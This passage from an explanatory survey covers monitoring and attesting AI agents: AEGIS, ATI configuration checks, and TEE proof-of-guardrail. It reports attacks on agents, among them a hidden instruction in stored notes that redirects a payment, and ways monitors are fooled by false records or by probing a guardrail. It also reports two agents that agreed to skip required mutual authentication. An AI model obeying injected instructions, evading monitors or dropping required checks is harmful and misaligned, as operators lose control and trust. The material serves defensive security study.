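AEGIS would probably miss the purchasing agent's payment. The profile would have to permit connections to the bank, and the collector records the connection and the amount of data but not the account number inside the encrypted message. Li and colleagues call this kind of gap a policy specification problem, since an action that the profile permits is not a violation. AEGIS also responds after an action instead of preventing it. Its half-second response is fast enough to interrupt a large data transfer, but the bank may already have accepted a payment order by then.

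AEGIS also depends on the kernel and the collector being trustworthy, so a hostile operator could send the verifier a false record that looks clean. Li and colleagues did not test migration, which could also reset an agent's data allowance. The collector keeps running totals of what each process has read and written, and these would restart from zero on the new host unless they moved with the agent or the central verifier kept them.

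### Checking the model, tools and prompt

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, deal with agents that work for different organisations and send each other requests. A separate program, the monitor, checks each request before an agent's model sees it. Besides checking the sender's key and certificate, it makes three comparisons:

- the model in use with the approved model;
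- the agent's web-search tool with the approved one, by module and function name;
- a SHA-256 hash of the system prompt, the agent's standing instructions, with the hash of the approved prompt.

Comparing names is weaker than comparing hashes, because somebody could put new code under the old name.

Nguyen and Husain tested ATI in a simulation of eight organisations. They ran most attacks 75 times, using five models, five wordings and three repetitions, and a panel of five language models judged whether each attempt succeeded. Four of the five judges were also among the models under test. The share of attempts stopped was:

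| Attack | No defence | With identity, certificate and configuration checks |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Replacing the web-search tool | 79% | 100% |
| Altering the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Hiding an instruction in stored notes | 51% | 52% |

The result for model replacement is useful for migration. The substitute model performed its task, so its behaviour did not reveal the change, but a direct comparison detected it every time.

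The last attack is the closest to the purchasing agent's case. Notes about a student contained a hidden instruction, and the checks made no difference because the model, tool and prompt were all approved. Two models never resisted the attack, while another resisted it in 93% of attempts. An agent's resistance to instructions already in its memory could therefore change sharply if an operator switches its model during a move.

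The perfect scores in the table show that the monitor compares configurations correctly, not that ATI can obtain honest measurements from a remote machine. The simulation ran in one process, and the monitor compared configurations directly instead of checking signed reports. Nguyen and Husain argue that signatures would have added nothing there, because no separate, untrusted party produced the measurements. They released a software package in which the sender's host does sign a report, but the attack results don't come from that package. A compromised host could sign a false report, and they suggest using TPMs or TEEs to address this.

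### The disagreement over what attestation adds

Attestation is useful because behavioural checks rely on components that could be tampered with. AEGIS is useless if the operator can replace the collector, and ATI is useless if the host can misreport its model. Attestation can show that the approved monitor is running with the approved rules. It also helps that the monitor is ordinary software, separate from the agent, because agents can disregard their instructions. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe an evaluation in which two agents agreed to skip part of the mutual authentication their instructions required. The researchers who ran it concluded that the language models had treated the policy as negotiable.

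Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system on this principle in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. A guardrail is a program that screens an agent's inputs, answers or use of tools. The TEE first measures an open-source guardrail and a wrapper that carries all the agent's traffic, then loads the developer's private agent. For each answer, the TEE signs the measurement along with a hash of the user's request and the answer. The user can then confirm that the guardrail ran, without being shown how the agent works.

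In tests on Amazon's cloud, verification failed every time the team altered the guardrail, the signed document or the answer. Running inside the TEE made the guardrails and the agent's answers 25% to 38% slower, and each signed document added a tenth of a second.

The objection to such proof is that people may think it establishes more than it does. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that a TEE faithfully executes whatever code it receives and cannot verify that an agent's intent was legitimate. Jin and colleagues make the same objection to their own system and warn against advertising it as proof of safety. One of their guardrails, Llama Guard 3, detected only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test, so a valid proof could accompany many unsafe answers. A dishonest developer can also keep testing against an open-source guardrail until something gets past it. Kurtz and Krawiecka add that individually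 approved tools can be dangerous in combination, for example when one reads confidential files and another sends email.

Both sides largely agree about what the technology can establish but disagree about how customers will interpret it. Misplaced confidence is a plausible risk, but it is unmeasured because Jin and colleagues did not test how users understand the proof. An operator can reduce this risk by describing exactly what passed. For example, a customer can check the claim "this version of the guardrail screened this answer" but not the claim "this agent is secure."

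For the purchasing agent, the most useful thing to attest would be the gateway that holds the bank token. If the gateway checks every account number against a supplier list that the agent can't edit, it would block the order to the thief whatever the agent's memory contained. The gateway program is small enough that the hospital could prove it does this, and attestation would show that the same program held the token after the move. The gateway would still let the agent order €12,000 of unnecessary supplies from a listed supplier, unless it also had a rule against that.
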